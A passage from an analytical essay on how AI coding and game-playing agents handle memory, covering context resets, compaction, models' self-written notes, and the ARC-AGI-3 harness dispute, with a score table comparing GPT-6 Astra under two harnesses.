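The evidence for the coding changes is informal. An Anthropic engineer removed parts of the harness and inspected the resulting applications. At first, the engineer removed many parts at once, but the results got worse and it was unclear which parts had mattered, so the engineer switched to removing one at a time. In a test with Opus 4.6, the agents built a music-production program in about four hours for $124, and the main agent worked coherently for more than two of those hours. This shows that the model could manage a long run without resets, but not whether resets would have made the program better or worse.

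The same post compares a full harness with a single agent working alone, both using Opus 4.5. Each was asked to build a program for making video games. The single agent's program made games that did not respond to the controls. The harness cost over 20 times as much to run, and its program had a playable game. But the harness also had a planning agent and a testing agent that found faults for the builder to fix, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of memory.

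Dropping the resets gave the coding agent more continuity, because it carried a summary of its own session instead of starting from files. Anthropic called the old resets "dead weight" in its April post, but this applies to resets, not to memory. The conclusion also may not extend to search, where DeepSeek and others still clear the history of 2026 models.

The BrowseComp scores also need care, because a newer model may search better for reasons unrelated to compaction, and Anthropic gives no scores without compaction for comparison. Scores on this benchmark also depend heavily on the conditions. The same post reports that Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% in another set-up and 61.6% when it could filter its own tool outputs. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% whatever its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5's score rose with the budget. This is better evidence that models improved at compaction, but the post gives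 only Opus 4.5's final score, not its score at each budget.

### Notes that models write for themselves

Sonnet 4.5 often wrote notes without being told to. In Devin, it created files such as SUMMARY.md, both for the user and for its own later use. Cognition thought it might be able to remove some of its own memory software and let the model manage memory itself.

In its notes, the model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details. When Cognition relied on these notes without its own compaction and summary systems, performance fell and the agent lacked specific knowledge it needed. Cognition attributes this to the model being unable to predict what it might need later, a difficulty that theory predicts for anyone who writes a summary before seeing the next question. In some cases, the agent used more tokens on summaries than on the problem. It also wrote longer summaries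 when its context window was shorter.

Cognition published no figures for the loss. It reported that the rebuilt Devin scored 12% higher on an internal test of junior-developer tasks, but that figure covers the new model and all the other changes. Cognition also thought better prompts could probably improve the notes.

Devin's memory includes information that the model could not have written down during the task. According to AI Engineer, Devin stores corrections from people in a feature called Knowledge. If someone corrects an omission in one code migration, Devin can use the correction in the next one. A second feature, Playbooks, stores procedures that users have spelled out step by step. An agent that relies only on its own notes would miss a correction made in another session unless something passed it on.

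Anthropic's account of its models playing the video game Pokémon suggests that later models write better notes. Each model played for thousands of steps, far more than fit in one context, and kept notes in a memory folder. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files and was still in the second town. Its notes recorded what characters in the game had told it, and two files were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of steps, Claude Opus 4.6 had ten files organised into directories and had won three gym badges, which mark progress in the game.

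Opus 4.6 also kept a file of lessons from its failures. One entry explained how to defeat an opponent before it could use a particular combination of moves. Another listed a stretch of wall that the model had confirmed it could not pass. The second entry resembles the failed refund approach in the payment example, because the screen doesn't show that the agent has already tried to get through.

The comparison does not separate the effect of better notes from that of better play. Opus 4.6 would probably have got further than Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with the same notes, and getting further gave it more events worth recording. Swapping the models' folders would help: if Opus played much worse with the older model's 31 files, that would suggest the quality of the notes matters a great deal. Running each model with an empty folder would measure the memory gap. Anthropic reports neither test.

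### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

The clearest numbers come from ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark whose organiser tested the same model with two kinds of memory. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so the agent must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan its moves. The screen shows the current position but not the rules, which the agent has to learn from the results of its earlier moves. In theory, forgetting those results should therefore greatly reduce its score.

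Scores depend on how many actions the agent takes compared with people who played the same games. An agent that has to rediscover a rule can lose points even if it finishes the game.

In July 2026, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not the thinking behind them. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. GPT-5.6 Sol spent a long time on each move because it had to reinterpret the game every turn.

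OpenAI ran the same model on the public games with two changes. It kept the reasoning between moves and compacted old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI did not score the two changes separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without company-specific features makes comparisons fair. There was also a dispute over whether the official harness used an older OpenAI interface that lacked some of these features. The underlying disagreement is about what the benchmark should measure. ARC Prize's early account of the games lists memory among the abilities they test, including how a player chooses to store what it has learned. On that view, a model that writes poor notes deserves a lower score.

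In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways and published both sets of results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes what each harness carries between steps:

- **Standard harness.** The model carries forward visible notes that it chooses to keep. The interface is the same for every company's models.
- **Provider Adapter harness.** The harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between requests and uses compaction for longer conversations. OpenAI designed these features for its own models.

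The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The table compares the harnesses at the same setting, on 55 private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
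| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, but the difference is at least 35.9 points at every setting, which is too large to be due to chance. Extra computation does not explain it either, because the better harness also cost less each time. In many tests of resets, by contrast, the agent that did better also did more work.

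### How much of the difference is memory

Both harnesses used the same model on the same games, and the differences ARC Prize describes all concern what the model can use from earlier steps. If all of that counts as memory, then memory probably explains nearly the whole difference in scores. However, this difference isn't the gap between agents with and without memory, because an agent in the Standard harness keeps its notes. ARC Prize didn't publish scores for an agent that starts every move with only the current screen.

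If agents with notes do at least as well as agents with no memory, the full memory gap at maximum effort is at least 35.9 points. By the same calculation as for MemoryArena, the notes recovered at most 64% of the gap (62.7/98.6) at maximum effort and at most 18% at low effort. These calculations treat the Provider Adapter as the full-history condition, although it compacts long conversations.

ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense compared with those of other models. Astra invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the order of planned moves. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. In a game with fixed rules, a few such lines could in principle hold everything an agent needs. But an agent still working out the rules cannot be sure which observations will matter,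 and the reasoning it loses may include guesses it did not think worth recording.

The Provider Adapter raised the model's score by 61.5 points even with reasoning effort set to "none", when the model should have little or no private reasoning to preserve. Some of the benefit may therefore come from compaction or from how the interface presents earlier steps. The model may also keep some useful hidden state at that setting.

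Oddly, Astra also scored higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning effort (17.5%). With no private reasoning, the model may put more of its thinking into visible notes, which the harness keeps, whereas at low effort it may think privately and then lose the result. ARC Prize does not test this explanation, and with one run per setting, the difference could have another cause.

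Training could also account for part of the difference. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained and with summaries of long conversations. The Standard harness removes both the information and the format the model was trained on. The CompactionRL experiments suggest that the change of format alone can lower a score, so a model trained to play from short notes might lose much less than Astra did. OpenAI adds that dropping only the oldest messages keeps the model's context fuller for much of the game, which can slightly impair its performance.

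Memory alone was not enough to produce Astra's scores. With both of OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, though these are not the games in the table. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a large improvement from the newer model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. That comparison changes both the model and the harness.

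ARC Prize also reports that runs with the Provider Adapter were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens than runs with the Standard harness. These figures cover only the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both harnesses. If ARC Prize ran all 25 public and 55 semi-private games at all six settings, that is about a third of the 480 combinations.

Other harnesses add more than memory. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code and built software for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. These programs store what the agent has learned in a form it can rerun, but they also do some of the planning. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building agents, report that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in their harness,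 compared with 30.16% officially. Neither case shows how much of the performance depends on memory, because neither includes a test that changes only the memory.

### What self-reports can show

A company that sells a memory feature has little reason to publish a test in which the feature made no difference. Anthropic reported its 39% gain in the announcement of the tool, and OpenAI ended its post by recommending its own interface. Cognition's memory systems are part of what it sells, so it had reason to find that they beat the model's own notes.

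Some reports are more credible because they go against the company's interest. Anthropic described context anxiety as a flaw in its own model, and later admitted that the remedy it had built was no longer useful. Cognition reported the behaviour separately, so it is unlikely to have come from one harness. Informal observations can show that a problem exists in real products, and they are often specific enough for others to look for it.

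Developers' reports are much less useful for estimating the size of the gap. An engineer cannot detect a five-point loss by judging one finished application. Developers also often change the harness when they switch to a new model, which makes the effects hard to separate. A company may describe the long run that produced a working music program and leave out others that stalled.

OpenAI's claim about ARC-AGI-3 was easier to check because the company named the settings and gave scores with and without them. OpenAI tested on the public games. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, these are not a valid measure of progress because developers can tune their systems to them. ARC Prize then found a large difference on games the public had not seen, although it used a newer model.

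Companies could also measure the memory gap in their own products, where many tasks stop and resume. They could withhold the handoff note from a random sample of low-risk tasks, leave the files in place, and compare completion rates, costs and user corrections with those for ordinary handoffs. The difference would show how much the note helps. A third group given the full history would show how much the note leaves out.
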